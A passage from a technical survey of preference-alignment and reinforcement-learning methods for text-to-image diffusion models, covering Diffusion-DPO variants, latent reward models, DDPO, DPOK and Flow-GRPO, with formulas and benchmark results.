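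A model can still learn from the difference between two images when both are worse than its own. Diffusion-DPO improved SDXL using the same data that made it worse when it was trained to imitate the images. Geng and colleagues' language models similarly learned from pairs of weak answers. But stored pairs can't correct faults that only the current model has. If a new model tends to blur backgrounds and all the images in the dataset are sharp throughout, the labels never penalise the blur.

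The remedy is to generate pairs with the model being trained and have people or a scorer label them. This removes the mismatch at the start of training, but the mismatch returns as the policy changes. It also loses the main convenience of stored data, because every new model needs new images and labels.

### Recovering the path from noise to image

The second mismatch comes from the forward-noising approximation, which adds fresh noise to the finished image instead of using the latents that led to it. Three methods are designed to approximate those latents more closely.

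*InPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the denoiser as a model that can jump from any noise level to a clean image in one step. For each stored image, it runs a deterministic sampler backwards (DDIM inversion) to find a noisy latent from which that jump would give a result close to the image. It trains the denoiser only on these latents. The method needed 400 training steps on SDXL, and people preferred its images to those of both Diffusion-DPO and the original model. Each inversion requires extra runs of the denoiser, so the saving in time is smaller than the saving in steps.

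*Inversion-DPO* uses the same technique to recover the whole path and assumes that the policy would follow it exactly. The four errors in the loss then reduce to two terms, one per image, each measuring how far the policy's prediction is from the reference model's. Training converged more than twice as fast as with the baseline. The team also applied the method to scenes with several objects in specified relations, using a new dataset of 11,140 annotated images.

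A simpler solution for flow-matching models is to save the noise when generating the image. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*, and call the method PNAPO. Rectified flow is flow matching with nearly straight paths, so the line between the saved noise and the finished image approximates the real path. Training mixes image and noise as in ordinary flow matching, but uses the saved noise instead of drawing new noise.

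PNAPO can't use Pick-a-Pic because that dataset doesn't include the noise. The team instead generated two images for each of 20,000 prompts with the model they were about to train, which also removes the initial mismatch between the stored images and the model's own. An automatic scorer, HPSv2.1, chose the winner of each pair.

PNAPO also adjusts β. It multiplies β by 2σ(δ) − 1, where δ is the difference between the two images' scores, and gradually halves β later in training. A score difference of 3 keeps 91% of β, a difference of 1 keeps 46%, and a pair with equal scores has no effect. Here are the results for FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open model:

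| Training | Median HPSv2.1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 30.50 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 30.84 |
| With saved noise | 31.08 |
| With adjusted β | 30.96 |
| With both | 31.71 |

Saving the noise accounts for only 0.24 of the 0.87-point gain over Diffusion-DPO. Most of the rest appears when β also depends on the score difference. Since HPSv2.1 supplied the labels, set β and measured the result, this table is weak evidence of what people would prefer.

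GenEval is a more independent test because it checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. PNAPO raised FLUX's score from 0.65 to 0.69 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's from 0.68 to 0.73, while Diffusion-DPO raised each by 0.01. Training FLUX with PNAPO took 35 GPU-hours instead of 422.

In a study where ten people each judged 20 pairs, PNAPO got 72% for visual appeal, 56% for overall preference and 52% for fit to the prompt. If these were choices between two images, only the result for visual appeal is clearly above chance.

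### The reference model as an obstacle

The reference model keeps the policy near its starting point, which is a drawback if people prefer images unlike those the original model makes. It also has to run on every noisy latent. Margin-aware preference optimisation (MaPO) uses no reference model. In Fu and colleagues' tests, this shortened a training step from 183 to 162 seconds and reduced memory use from 57.0 to 53.8 GB.

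The drawback is that the reference model no longer corrects for how hard an image is to denoise. Denoising errors are larger for a crowded street than for a clear sky, regardless of which image people prefer. On SDXL, MaPO scored slightly higher than Diffusion-DPO on one automatic scorer, HPSv2 (0.2934 against 0.2927), but lower on another, ImageReward (0.97 against 1.02).

Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, keep a reference model but regularly replace it with the current policy. This lets the policy move further, but its errors can also grow out of control, because after each replacement the policy can lower the loss by raising them again. In the example with errors of 1.05 and 1.40, replacing the reference puts the loss back at 0.693. The policy can then lower it to 0.160 again by raising the errors to 1.10 and 1.80.

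Kang and colleagues replace the reference model during training, but stop once its KL divergence from the original model, estimated on a few preferred images, passes a threshold. They also train more often at high noise levels, where an image's layout takes shape. The policy's implicit rewards were smaller at those levels and agreed less often with the preference labels.

On average across five automatic scorers, the method beat Diffusion-DPO in 67% to 70% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, depending on the prompts, and in 61% on SDXL. On SDXL, it also beat MaPO in 65% of comparisons and InPO in 58%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it beat simple imitation less often, in 56% of comparisons on the Pick-a-Pic prompts.

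### Applying preferences as guidance

Another approach leaves the original model unchanged and applies the preferences during image generation. Jiang and colleagues developed their work on classifier-free guidance in response to overfitting in Diffusion-DPO. They demonstrate the overfitting with points in eight clusters, half of them labelled as good. Even in two dimensions, Diffusion-DPO moved away from the ideal distribution, and longer training made it collapse onto a few kinds of output.

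Their method trains a copy of the model with Diffusion-DPO for only a few iterations, then exaggerates what the copy has learned at every sampling step:

$$\tilde\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{DPO}} - \varepsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

If the original model predicts 0.20 for one number and the tuned copy predicts 0.25, a weight w of 3 gives 0.35. Users can change w without retraining.

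A second version fine-tunes one copy of the model on preferred images and another on rejected images, both with the ordinary denoising loss instead of the DPO loss. It then adds w times the difference between their predictions to the original model's prediction. Neither copy is trained to make its errors larger, so the failure described above can't arise during training, though a large w can still push the combined prediction too far.

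On Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, both versions had higher rewards from six automatic scorers, lower FID and more varied images than Diffusion-DPO. But generating an image takes more computation, because two or three networks must run at each step.

### Lists, geometry and games

Three methods from 2026 change the objective itself. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, address the information that pairs throw away. Pick-a-Pic has several images for many prompts, but a pairwise loss sees only two at a time and ignores how much better one is. Their method, LAIR, has a reward model score all N images for a prompt and gives each image a weight:

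$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}} - \frac{1}{N}$$

Here τ sets how strongly the best scores dominate. With three images scoring 1.79, 1.10 and 0 and τ = 1, the weights are 0.27, −0.03 and −0.23. Write $s_i$ for the improvement in image i's denoising error over the reference model. The loss is

$$-\sum_i w_i s_i + \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_i s_i^2,$$

and it is lowest when $s_i = N w_i / (2\lambda)$. At λ = 1 the targets are 0.40, −0.05 and −0.35. Every image has its own finite target, so making the worst image much worse can't compensate for a rising error on the best one. LAIR outperformed strong baselines in image generation, scenes with several objects and image editing, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. But it learns from a reward model's scores, including that model's mistakes.

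In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) focus on the direction of the errors. Realistic images occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all latents. Moving along this surface changes one realistic image into another, while moving off it damages the image. Diffusion-DPO's squared error does not distinguish between errors in these two directions.

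An experiment with a circle in a 32-dimensional space illustrates this. Points on the right half were preferred. Diffusion-DPO, KTO and InPO all moved the model's outputs to the right, but left many of them off the circle, while the new method, APO, kept its outputs close to the circle. APO penalises errors more heavily in directions where a small change to the noisy latent strongly changes the reference model's prediction, since these directions tend to lead off the surface. It estimates this sensitivity by nudging the latent in random directions and running the reference model again. On real image models, APO had an average win rate above 60% against existing methods, needed fewer training steps and preserved variety.

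*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) addresses circular preferences by applying the game between two policies to images. In each round, the previous policy generates pairs of images, a preference model picks the winner of each pair, and the new policy is trained on the labelled pairs. The loss has the same form as Diffusion-DPO's, but it replaces the reference model's errors with a weighted average of the original model's errors and the previous policy's. With all the weight on the original model, the method becomes Diffusion-DPO on freshly generated images.

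Each round trains the new policy to beat its predecessor rather than to reach a fixed set of scores. The loss within a round is still a logistic function of the difference between two images' scores, as in Bradley-Terry. The method outperformed earlier preference methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but it generates new images throughout training, so its advantage over Diffusion-DPO may come partly from fresh data rather than from the game formulation.

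## Scoring noisy latents instead of finished images

People judge only finished images, so Diffusion-DPO and D3PO give every noisy latent the same label as the image it belongs to. Several newer methods score the noisy latents themselves, so that each denoising step gets its own label.

### Why the better image can have the worse latent

Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, compare two images for the prompt "a brown purse abandoned on a green bench". The preferred image fits the prompt better, but its purse has visible flaws on the right side, while the purse in the rejected image has none. The preference label is right for the early steps, which mostly settle the layout, but at the later steps it trains the model towards the flawed purse. When an image is preferred for its detail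 instead, the early steps get the wrong label.

Chance adds further errors. The sampler adds fresh noise at every step, so one noisy latent can turn into many different images. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*, therefore define the value of a noisy latent as the average reward of the images that could come from it:

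$$r_t(x, z_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, z_0) \mid x, z_t\big]$$

Suppose images from latent A score 7 or 5 with equal probability, and images from latent B score 6.5 or 4.5 with equal probability. A's average score is 6 and B's is 5.5. But a quarter of the time A produces a 5 and B a 6.5, so ranking the latents by their finished images trains the policy towards the worse one. Ren and colleagues found pairs of trajectories whose ranking at an intermediate step was the reverse of their final ranking, according to both an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward.

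Comparing two separate trajectories causes trouble even if every label is right. D3PO moves the policy's predicted mean towards the latent that the preferred trajectory reached, and away from the one that the rejected trajectory reached. If the denoiser responds to both inputs in much the same way, the two pushes combine to

$$(z^w_{t-1} - z^l_{t-1}) + (\mu^l - \mu^w),$$

where $\mu^w$ and $\mu^l$ are the predicted means. Suppose that for one number in the latent, the preferred trajectory had a mean of 0.60 and reached 0.62, while the rejected one had a mean of 0.20 and reached 0.30. The combined push is 0.32 − 0.40 = −0.08. It lowers the number, although the preferred latent has the higher value.

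TailorPO (Ren et al.) draws two candidates for the next latent from the same current latent. Both candidates then have the same predicted mean, which cancels out of the gradient, so training shifts this mean in the direction from the rejected candidate to the preferred one. With an aesthetic predictor as the reward, ranking each step separately raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average score from 5.79 to 6.40, and also drawing both candidates from the same latent raised it to 6.69. D3PO, which copies the final image's label to every step, reached 6.46, so separate rankings alone did not improve on copying the label.

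### Scorers built for finished images

Averaging the reward over many images for every latent would take too much computation. TailorPO instead runs the denoiser once to predict the clean latent, decodes the prediction into an image and scores that image with an ordinary reward model.

The reward model can be one of the fairly small scorers described earlier (ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2) or a larger one. HPSv3, for example, starts from a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input, and replaces its text output with a score. Some vision-language judges write out their reasoning before giving a score.

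These scorers were all trained on finished images, so their scores for one-step predictions are unreliable at high noise levels. Predictions from very noisy latents look blurred, unlike anything in the scorers' training data. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also notes that these predictions are often inaccurate early in sampling. Ordinary scorers don't take the noise level as an input either, so they may give an image a lower score for lacking detail that later steps would have added.

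To test the one-step prediction, Ren and colleagues generated 100 images from each of many noisy latents and compared their average score with the prediction's score. With 12 of 20 denoising steps left, the average error was 5% for the aesthetic score and 23% for the size of the compressed image file. With four steps left, the errors were 1% and 4%. After long training, the aesthetic error with 12 steps left rose to 13%.

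Ren and colleagues argue that DPO needs only the ranking of two candidates, which small errors rarely change. However, they also trained with 16 and 20 steps to go, where the predictions are probably worse, and their check did not cover those steps.

### Step-aware preference optimisation

Liang and colleagues had already introduced the shared starting latent in 2024, in step-aware preference optimisation (SPO), together with a scorer trained on noisy images. Each denoising step goes as follows:

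1. The policy draws four candidates for the next latent from the current one.
2. The scorer ranks them, and the best and worst become the preferred and rejected latents.
3. The DPO loss compares how probable the policy and the reference model make each of these two steps.
4. Sampling continues from one of the four candidates, chosen at random.

The random choice mattered. When Liang and colleagues always continued from the best candidate, or always from the worst, Stable Diffusion 1.5 got lower scores from all four automatic scorers than it had before training. But TailorPO continues from the preferred candidate and still improves the model, so the result may depend on other parts of the training method.

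Candidates from the same latent share a layout and differ only in detail. This suits Liang and colleagues' aim of making images more attractive. SPO raised SDXL's aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.36, compared with 6.02 for Diffusion-DPO. But on GenEval, which tests how well images match the prompt, SPO raised the score only from 0.534 to 0.552, while Diffusion-DPO reached 0.596. After one step, SDXL's candidates were so similar that the scorer could hardly distinguish them, so for that model the program runs four steps before comparing them.

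The scorer is a version of PickScore that also receives the noise level. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned it on pairs from Pick-a-Pic after adding the same noise to both images. It still predicts the clean image before scoring, but it has been trained on such predictions. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with this step-aware scorer raised the model's PickScore from 20.53 to 21.43. Training with the original PickScore as the scorer lowered it from the same baseline to 20.28, even though PickScore was also the evaluation metric.

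The step-aware scorer also has limits. SPO creates no pairs above noise level 750 out of 1,000, because including the noisiest steps reduced the PickScore to 19.77.

Training this scorer is somewhat circular, because it learns from the labels for finished images that SPO was meant to replace. The problem is smaller than it seems, because the misleading labels average out with enough data. Many different pairs of images look alike under enough noise, and if the first image wins in 60% of those pairs, the loss is lowest when the scorer predicts 60%. Real datasets may be too small for the errors to average out, which is one reason to filter or soften the labels.

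### The Latent Reward Model

A denoiser already processes noisy latents at every noise level, with the prompt and the noise level as inputs. Zhang and colleagues therefore turned the denoiser into a scorer, the Latent Reward Model (LRM). It scores noisy latents directly, without predicting a clean latent or using the decoder.

The LRM runs the noisy latent through the first half and the middle of the denoiser and averages the internal features over all positions in the image. For the middle part, it applies the formula for classifier-free guidance to the features, with w = 7.5, which makes them depend more on the prompt. A trained layer turns the image features into a vector v, and another turns the text encoder's output into a vector u. The score is

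$$r(x, z_t, t) = \tau\, \frac{v \cdot u}{\lVert v \rVert\, \lVert u \rVert},$$

where τ is a scale factor. The score is high when the two vectors point in the same direction.

For each training pair, the program encodes both images, picks a random noise level, adds that much noise to both latents and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to their scores. Training updates the denoiser and text encoder but not the autoencoder.

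Filtering out many of the conflicting pairs helped, but most of the improvement occurred without it. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the LRM raised its PickScore from 20.56 to 21.49 without the filter and to 21.69 with it.

#### Training at high noise levels

Latent preference optimisation (LPO) uses the LRM to train a generator. Like SPO, it draws four candidates from one latent and trains on the best and the worst, but it discards pairs whose scores are too close. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the strictest threshold keeps a pair only if the best candidate has a predicted probability of at least 75% of beating the worst, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.10. At low noise levels, where candidates differ less, the threshold drops to 67.5%.

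LPO trains at all noise levels from 0 to 950, where SPO stops at 750. The next table shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues restricted LPO to part of that range on Stable Diffusion 1.5:

| Noise levels used in training | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.426 | 5.47 |
| 0 to 200 | 0.401 | 5.43 |
| 250 to 450 | 0.430 | 5.53 |
| 500 to 700 | 0.444 | 5.74 |
| 750 to 950 | 0.483 | 5.85 |
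| 0 to 950 | 0.484 | 5.95 |

Almost the entire improvement on GenEval comes from the noisiest quarter of the steps, which SPO had to leave out. This makes sense because GenEval tests objects and their positions, which the early steps largely decide. The aesthetic score also improved most there, which is more surprising.

The scorer needs the correct noise level as input. When Zhang and colleagues set the LRM's noise level input to zero for every latent, the trained model's GenEval score fell to 0.322.

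LPO raised SDXL's GenEval score from 0.494 to 0.593, compared with 0.578 for Diffusion-DPO and 0.505 for SPO. Its aesthetic score matched SPO's. Five expert raters also preferred LPO's images to those of both other methods, although its advantage in how well images fit the prompt was small.

SPO's developers thought their method wouldn't work with flow-matching models, because the sampler adds no noise and all four candidates would be identical. Zhang and colleagues solved this by using a noisy version of the sampler. LPO then raised Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's PickScore from 21.74 to 22.29 and its GenEval score from 0.673 to 0.686.

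#### How much faster it is

With four candidates per step, drawing and scoring them takes about a sixth of the time that SPO needs. Zhang and colleagues report these total training times in hours on an A100 GPU, including the time to train the scorer:

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 240 | 2,560 |
| SPO | 80 | 234 |
| LPO | 23 | 92 |

LPO thus trains 10 to 28 times as fast as Diffusion-DPO and 2.5 to 3.5 times as fast as SPO. The comparison with Diffusion-DPO is rough, because Liang and colleagues give different training times for it, 384 and 4,800 GPU-hours. The training setups also differ, since LPO trains a small set of added weights on 4,000 prompts, while Diffusion-DPO's published models were trained on more than 800,000 pairs. The comparison with SPO better isolates the effect of the scorer, because both methods used the same number of prompts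 and the same kind of added weights.

### DiNa-LRM and uncertainty that grows with noise

Noise hides the reasons why one image beat another, so a scorer should predict the winner with less certainty at high noise levels. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, build this into the loss of their own latent scorer, DiNa-LRM. They replace Bradley-Terry with Thurstone's model, in which raters perceive quality with a Gaussian error, and make the size of the error, $s_t$, grow with the noise level t:

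$$P(z^w_t \succ z^l_t \mid x, t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r(x, z^w_t, t) - r(x, z^l_t, t)}{\sqrt{2}\, s_t}\right), \qquad s_t^2 = 2t^2 + 0.01$$

Here t runs from 0 for a clean latent to 1 for pure noise. With a score gap of 0.5, the higher-scoring latent is almost certain to win at t = 0, but has a 73% chance at t = 0.4 and a 62% chance at t = 0.8.

The network can offset this by spreading its scores further apart at high noise levels, and it partly did. The average gap between preferred and rejected latents grew from 0.27 at t = 0.01 to 1.41 at t = 0.8. By the formula, these gaps correspond to winning probabilities of 97% and 81%, so the predictions still became less confident. However, scores from different noise levels are not comparable.

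The loss on a pair is $1 - \sqrt{P}$, where P is the predicted probability of the recorded preference. Because this loss never exceeds 1, a few mislabelled pairs can't dominate training, as they could with the usual logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit.

DiNa-LRM takes its features from three layers in the first half of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model with 2 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues trained it for one pass over about 0.8 million pairs from HPDv3. Although it can score latents at any noise level, they mainly use it to judge finished images. They add noise up to t = 0.4 before scoring, because accuracy was highest at medium noise levels and lower for almost clean latents. Combining features from three noise levels improved accuracy further.

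The table gives the share of human choices that each scorer predicted correctly, on average over four test sets and on HPDv3 alone:

| Scorer | Input | Average | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Image | 65.3% | 58.7% |
| PickScore | Image | 69.5% | 65.7% |
| HPSv2 | Image | 70.1% | 64.7% |
| UnifiedReward (vision-language) | Image | 72.8% | 72.0% |
| UnifiedReward-Think (reasons first) | Image | 69.6% | 66.1% |
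| HPSv3 (vision-language) | Image | 74.8% | 76.0% |
| LRM, based on SDXL | Latent | 61.7% | 53.8% |
| DiNa-LRM | Latent | 71.5% | 75.0% |
| DiNa-LRM, three noise levels | Latent | 72.5% | 74.9% |

DiNa-LRM comes close to the best vision-language scorer on HPDv3, the source of its training data. On the ImageReward test set, it was right only 60% of the time, compared with 67% for HPSv3.

DiNa-LRM's ten-point lead over the older latent scorer, the LRM, most likely comes from the training data, as the LRM learned from a filtered part of Pick-a-Pic. The newer base model doesn't explain the lead, because a version of DiNa-LRM built on SDXL also averaged 71.6%. The new formula is not the main reason either. With a constant uncertainty instead of one that grows with noise, the average fell only to 70.7%, or from 72.5% to 70.4% when three noise levels were combined. Training on a range of noise levels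 mattered more, since clean latents alone gave 64.9%, but the LRM also trained on a range. Liu and colleagues also suspect that data limit accuracy, because larger base models such as the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev did not improve it.

Each score depends on the random noise added to the latent, but changing the noise rarely changed the verdict on a pair. Over ten draws of noise per pair, an average of 2.3% of the verdicts differed from that pair's majority at t = 0.4, and 6.3% at t = 0.8.

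DiNa-LRM's main advantage over HPSv3 is that it uses less memory and computation. When training sends the reward's gradient back into the generator, HPSv3's gradient must also pass through the decoder. DiNa-LRM cut peak memory use by 51% and the computation for the reward by 71%.

In longer training runs with the latent scorer, the generator began to add people the prompt had not mentioned and to drift towards an anime style, while PickScore, which was not used in training, levelled off or fell. Liu and colleagues also warn that a latent scorer may miss flaws visible only in the pixels, and that theirs tends to score attractive images higher than ones that follow the prompt more closely.

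*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) tested its scorer on 54,170 pairs at a high noise level (t = 0.8) and found it more accurate than DiNa-LRM, the LRM and other latent scorers on three of four test sets. For video, where decoding takes even more computation, *Through the PRISM* (2026) scores latents at any noise level from the features of a frozen video model, so a program can pick the most promising candidate early. *LatSearch* (2026) labels each intermediate latent with a reward based on how similar that latent is to the finished one, instead of copying the final score.

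### One scorer per autoencoder

A latent scorer works only for generators that share its autoencoder, because another autoencoder represents the same image with different numbers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an LRM built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Using it to train Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has the same autoencoder, raised GenEval from 0.486 to 0.560. SDXL has a different autoencoder, and training it with the same scorer lowered GenEval from 0.494 to 0.409.

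DiNa-LRM also works only with generators that share its latent space, whereas scorers that take pixels work with any generator. A version trained on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium successfully guided the training of the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which uses the same latent space. A small model can therefore provide the scorer for a bigger one, but a generator with a new autoencoder needs a new scorer for its latents. Developers can still score that generator's finished images by encoding them with the scorer's own autoencoder, though this loses most of the saved computation.

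### Crediting the parts of an image that matter

A label for each noise level still treats every part of the image as equally responsible for the result. For the prompt "a robot with black visor and number 42 on its chest", one image may win only because its 42 is legible, yet Diffusion-DPO also trains on every difference in the background and the robot's pose. Earlier methods relied on masks, annotated objects or separate vision models to find the regions that matter. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds them using the frozen reference model that Diffusion-DPO already uses.

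The method adds the same noise to both images at four noise levels and measures the reference model's denoising error at each position. It then takes the absolute difference between the two images' errors, so errors of 0.1 and 0.4 give 0.3 whichever image won. The difference is largest where the images differ in a way that affects the model's denoising. Averaging the differences over the noise levels gives a weight for each position, and averaging them over the positions gives a weight for each noise level. These weights set the strength of the update at each position and noise level, while the preference label still sets its direction.

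To avoid extreme weights, ToPO averages each weight with a fixed default, which for positions is uniform. If the image had only two regions of equal size, the chest with a difference of 0.3 and the background with a difference of 0.1, the chest would get 75% of the weight before averaging and 62.5% after. The background's share would rise from 25% to 37.5%.

These weights can't distinguish a legible number from an irrelevant change in the background. ToPO therefore also uses the reference model's cross-attention, which links each word of the prompt to regions of the image. It gives more weight to words whose regions contain large differences, and then to those regions. In a controlled test, words for the relevant colour, shape or texture received 26% to 40% more weight than comparable words.

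Xu and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic v2 for only 500 updates. On SDXL, ToPO raised GenEval to 0.617, against 0.592 for Diffusion-DPO, while PickScore was nearly the same. In a blind study with 16 participants and 300 prompts, which allowed ties, ToPO won 63.3% of comparisons with Diffusion-DPO overall, 70.7% on visual appeal and 65.3% on fit to the prompt.

It is less clear that the weights help because they emphasise the right positions and noise levels. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ToPO reached a PickScore of 21.54, compared with 21.24 for the same method with uniform weights. Randomly shuffling the weights should have removed any benefit from good placement, but the score was still 21.38, about halfway between the two. On ImageReward, shuffled weights did worse than uniform ones. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be chance.

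ToPO also uses more compute than its small number of updates suggests, because it runs the reference model eight extra times for every pair, on each of the two images at four noise levels. But it needs no separate scorer or newly generated images. The reference model is a copy of the generator, so the two always share an autoencoder.

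## Optimising a reward through the denoising steps

RLHF makes high-scoring outputs more probable, but a latent diffusion model doesn't give the probability of a finished image. Its sampler produces the image in dozens of small steps, though, and the probability of each step is easy to compute. Reinforcement learning can therefore adjust the steps using the finished image's reward.

### Denoising steps as actions

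Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, call their version of this idea denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO). It has the same parts as any reinforcement learning problem:

- The state is the prompt x, the noise level t and the current latent $z_t$.
- The action is the next latent, $z_{t-1}$.
- The reward is r(x, z_0) for the finished image, and zero at every earlier step.

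The policy is the distribution from which the sampler draws the next latent:

$$\pi(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_\theta(z_t, t, x),\; \sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the value the sampler computes before adding fresh noise. D3PO divides the process in the same way but learns from pairs instead of rewards.

The log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps, so the policy-gradient identity for language models gives

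$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, z_0)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x, z_0) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log \pi(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x)\right].$$

This is exact, unlike the loss in Diffusion-DPO. Suppose that at some step, one number in the latent has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the sampler draws 0.50. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (0.50 − 0.40)/0.1² = 10. If the final image scores above average, the update moves the mean towards 0.50, which makes that draw more likely in future. If the image scores below average, the update moves the mean away from 0.50.

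Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps. In each round, they generated 256 new images, normalised the rewards separately for each prompt, and made four updates with PPO's clipping. They used classifier-free guidance in training as well as sampling, because images quickly got worse when they trained only the prediction conditioned on the prompt.

Reward-weighted regression keeps the ordinary denoising loss but gives high-scoring images more weight. DDPO earned more reward than this method for the same number of scored images on all three tasks, which rewarded small image files, large image files and high aesthetic scores. Fresher data could explain part of DDPO's advantage, since the regression used 10,000 images per round, but the regression still fell short of DDPO when given fresher data.

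DDPO can also use a reward that can't be written as a formula. In another experiment, a vision-language model described each image, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. Each prompt paired one of 45 animals with one of three activities, such as washing dishes. The original model never succeeded on some prompts, including "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would probably have taught it nothing. Training on all the prompts together improved results even on these, and the improvement extended to new animals and activities.

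### A KL penalty for each step

DDPO has no KL penalty. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, add one. Ideally it would measure how far the distribution of finished images has moved, but that again requires the probability of an image. They prove that the sum of the divergences at the individual steps is an upper bound:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(z_0 \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(z_0 \mid x)\big) \;\leq\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{z_t \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\lVert \mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]$$

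Each term on the right is the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance. If the policy shifts all 16,384 means by 1% of the noise's standard deviation, the divergence is 0.82 for one step and 41 for 50 steps. The images may have changed much less than this suggests, because two models can produce the same images through different intermediate steps. Keeping the sum small still keeps the images close to the reference model's, which is the purpose of the penalty.

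Fan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward scores, using 20,000 images for each of four prompts. The resulting images scored higher than those from a model fine-tuned on 20,000 reward-weighted images from the original model, and eight raters preferred them for both quality and fit to the prompt. Without the KL penalty, a model trained to draw a green rabbit produced oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. When the team trained on 104 prompts at once, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.22 to 0.55 and the aesthetic score stayed about the same.

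Black and colleagues trained DDPO on the same four prompts without a penalty and got higher scores than DPOK did with one, so the penalty didn't make the reward easier to raise. But for "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score had begun to fall by the time 25,000 images had been scored.

### One reward for dozens of steps

A single reward at the end doesn't show which steps affected it. Suppose a toy sampler has 50 steps, each of which adds a random number with variance 1, and the reward is the number added at one of those steps. The gradient estimate for that step has mean 1 and variance 2. For each of the other 49 steps, the estimate has mean 0 and variance 1. These steps raise the total variance from 2 to 51, so it takes about 25 times as many images to estimate the gradient equally well.

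Language models trained on a single reward per answer have the same problem, but the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes it as severe for images. One remedy is a value network, which predicts the final reward from an intermediate latent. Fan and colleagues found that this improved the final reward when they trained on many prompts. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) assigns credit to each step separately. Models that score noisy latents can also provide a signal at each step.

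Learning from an image also takes more computation than learning from a text answer. With guidance, generating an image in 50 steps takes 100 runs of the denoiser, each processing the whole latent, and training needs new runs at each step to compute gradients. A language model also generates in sequence, but it can store earlier computations and process only the newest token. Training it takes a single pass over the finished answer. Black and colleagues' runs took about four hours for 50,000 images on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, with a model that is small by current standards.

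### Adding noise to flow matching

The usual flow-matching sampler adds no noise during denoising, so its steps have no probabilities for reinforcement learning to raise or lower. It also leaves little room for exploration, because the images for a prompt vary only with the starting noise.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solve both problems by replacing the deterministic sampler with a random one. For a step of size h from noise level t, it computes

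$$z_{t-h} = z_t - h\,v_\theta - \frac{\sigma_t^2 h}{2t}\,\hat\varepsilon + \sigma_t \sqrt{h}\; \varepsilon', \qquad \hat\varepsilon = z_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta.$$

The first two terms are the usual deterministic step. The third removes some of the noise the network estimates is in the latent, and the last adds fresh noise ε′. The amounts balance so that, with very small steps, the latents at each noise level have the same distribution as with deterministic steps alone, although individual paths differ.

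To check this on one number, let the clean value always be 0, so that the noisy values have a standard deviation of 0.5 at t = 0.5. After a step of h = 0.1, the standard deviation should be 0.4. With $\sigma_t$ = 0.7, adding noise without the correction gives 0.457. The full formula gives 0.415, which is still slightly too high because the step is coarse. With h = 0.01, the formula gives 0.4901, and the correct value is 0.4900.

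Every step is now a draw from a normal distribution, so GRPO can train the policy. The policy generates a group of images for each prompt, and every step of an image's trajectory gets that image's advantage. The KL penalty at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the velocities predicted by the policy and the reference model.

#### What Flow-GRPO achieved

The team trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on three rewards. The first came from GenEval, which checks images with an object detector. The second measured how accurately a sign in the image showed the right text, and the third was PickScore. The first two give partial credit. An image with three giraffes instead of four earns 0.75 for counting, and a sign with one wrong letter in a four-letter word earns 0.75 for text.

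| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 63% | 95% |
| GenEval, counting | 50% | 95% |
| GenEval, position | 24% | 99% |
| Text in images | 59% | 92% |
| PickScore | 21.72 | 23.31 |

The GenEval result is less general than it looks, because the training prompts used GenEval's templates and the reward was GenEval's check. Some of the improvement did transfer to other material. On 20 kinds of object left out of training, the score rose from 64% to 90%. After training on two to four objects, the model drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On another benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, its spatial relations score rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while its texture score fell slightly.

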